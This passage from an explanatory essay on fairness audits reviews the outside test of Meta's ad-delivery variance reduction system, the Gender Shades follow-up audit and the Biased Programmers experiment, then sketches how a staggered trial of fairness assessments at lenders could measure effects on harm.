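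The case summary in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists five such reviews by the end of 2024. Few companies have had their repairs checked as often, but the reviewer checked the agreed measure and was not required to assess whether it was a good one.

### Lower variance, fewer people reached

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the system on. None of the adverts was about housing, because Meta could have rejected an unlabelled housing advert. Two were for a hair product and golf, which were likely to attract different groups, and the others were for universities, insurance and financial services. Each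 advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

The system did reduce variance. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every advert had a variance above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to reduce.

But the system also reduced the average number of people who saw an advert by 9.8% and raised the average cost of reaching each person by 12%. These are largely the same effect, since a fixed budget reaches fewer people when each one costs more to reach. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, fewer people in each group saw it when the system was on. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the groups become more equal without either one gaining.

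They found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

- The terms count impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance for gender is zero.
- Every advert counts equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. Meta could in theory meet its 10% target for race while leaving adverts like these unchanged, although the researchers don't show that it did.
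- The terms set no minimum for the total number of people who see an advert, so levelling down is allowed.

The problems were avoidable. When the researchers instead split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers could do this because they don't know users' race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

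The study was limited by its small size and by showing the adverts in each pair to different people, which kept them from competing with each other. Meta doesn't reveal the eligible audience, so the researchers had to estimate it from the average results of adverts with the system switched on. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. The estimate can't explain the whole change, though, because the hair-product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

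Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without the system. They tested only one advert this way, but the result suggests that the legal targets made a difference. Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only race and gender, although the original complaint also concerned religion, disability, family status and national origin.

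### After the court's oversight

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear what Meta has done with the system since then. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's help page on housing, job and financial adverts. Only two of 39 sentences had changed, and these concerned a video link and a menu. Meta could have strengthened, weakened or switched off the bid adjustments without editing that page.

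This leaves advertisers and users without an up-to-date check on whether the system still reduces variance. An outsider could run one by repeating the paired adverts, which would cost a few hundred dollars in advertising.

The evidence about Meta covers only who saw an advert. Timmaraju and colleagues, Guidehouse, and Imana and colleagues didn't check whether users then contacted a landlord or found a home. A person who sees one more advert may gain nothing, or may find a flat they would otherwise have missed.

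### Companies that an audit named

A public audit can put pressure on a company without court action. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. It named the suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and reported that the software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same set of photographs. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out:

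| Company | Errors overall | Errors for women with darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The contrast suggests that naming the first three companies pushed them to improve. If better technology alone explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

This comparison doesn't prove that the audit caused the named companies' improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so their error rates may also have been falling, from a higher starting point. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and with only three companies compared to two, other differences between them could explain the result. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they could have improved more on that test than on other faces.

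The improvement was in test scores, and a lower error rate doesn't always mean less harm. A mistake does little harm to the customer when a shop uses the software to count male and female customers. But a more accurate version of a related tool that police use to identify suspects could do more harm if they use it more often as a result.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Amsterdam and Meta each changed one system, so neither case shows what makes developers in general build fairer models. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias, and technical knowledge of AI ethics.

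They then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real performance they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. They also randomly changed some of the inputs to see how the predictions changed. This test helps to distinguish an algorithm that treats people differently because of one characteristic from one that is only inaccurate.

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it, and the rest came directly from the data.

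Release gates work by giving developers an incentive. If developers respond less to incentives when their data are poor, a gate will have the least effect where the data are worst. The bank's gate might work better if the bank first collected better records from group B.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about causes, but the engineers worked on an experimental task, and nobody lost a loan or a job because of their predictions. In a real company, even motivated engineers might lack the power to get better data.

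### How to measure the effect on harm

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an assessment on harm to people. The studies of medical device recalls come close to linking tests before release with failures afterwards, but much of the difference they found disappeared once researchers accounted for hardware.

A staggered trial could give better evidence. For example, a regulator supervising 60 lenders that all use automated loan models could choose 30 at random to start a fairness assessment this year. The other 30 would keep their existing safeguards until they start the assessment next year.

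The harm to measure could be the share of creditworthy people in group B whom a lender refuses. To see it, each lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and wait to learn who repays. The results might look like this:

| Creditworthy people in group B refused | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders with the assessment | 25% | 19% | −6 points |
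| Lenders still waiting | 25% | 23% | −2 points |

The first group improved by six points with the assessment, and the waiting lenders improved by two without it, so the assessment's estimated effect is four points. Without the waiting lenders for comparison, the estimate would have been six.

The number of lenders limits how small an effect the trial can detect. With k lenders in each group, the smallest effect that it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

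2.8 × (standard deviation between lenders) × √(2/k)

If lenders' refusal rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, a trial with 30 lenders in each group could detect an effect as small as about 4.3 points. Adjusting for each lender's rate before the trial could reduce this to about 2.6 points, if the earlier and later rates have a correlation of 0.8. Adding thousands of applicants at each lender would help much less than adding lenders, because the differences between lenders would remain.

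The trial would need some rules to keep the comparison honest:

- Researchers count every lender in the group that the lots assigned it to, even if its managers override the gate or the gate blocks its new model.
- They measure harm in the same way in both groups. A lender that has just started an assessment will look harder for problems, so it may report more of them even if its customers are better off.
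- They also measure refusals in group A and defaults in both groups, in case the repair moves harm from some people to others.

Waiting lenders may hear about the assessment and start improving early, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

The regulator could also test when an assessment should happen. It could assign some lenders a check of only the finished model and others an assessment that starts with the data and the choice of outcome. If both groups had the same number of wrongful refusals, the late check would be better because it costs less. This test would need more lenders than one comparing assessment with no assessment, because the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

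Trials that measure serious incidents would have to be much larger. If 6% of systems normally have an incident and assessment cuts that to 3%, a trial needs about 750 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is 1,500 systems, more than the 950 AI medical devices in the largest recall study described earlier. Wrongful refusals and investigations are far more common than recalls, so researchers could learn from them sooner.
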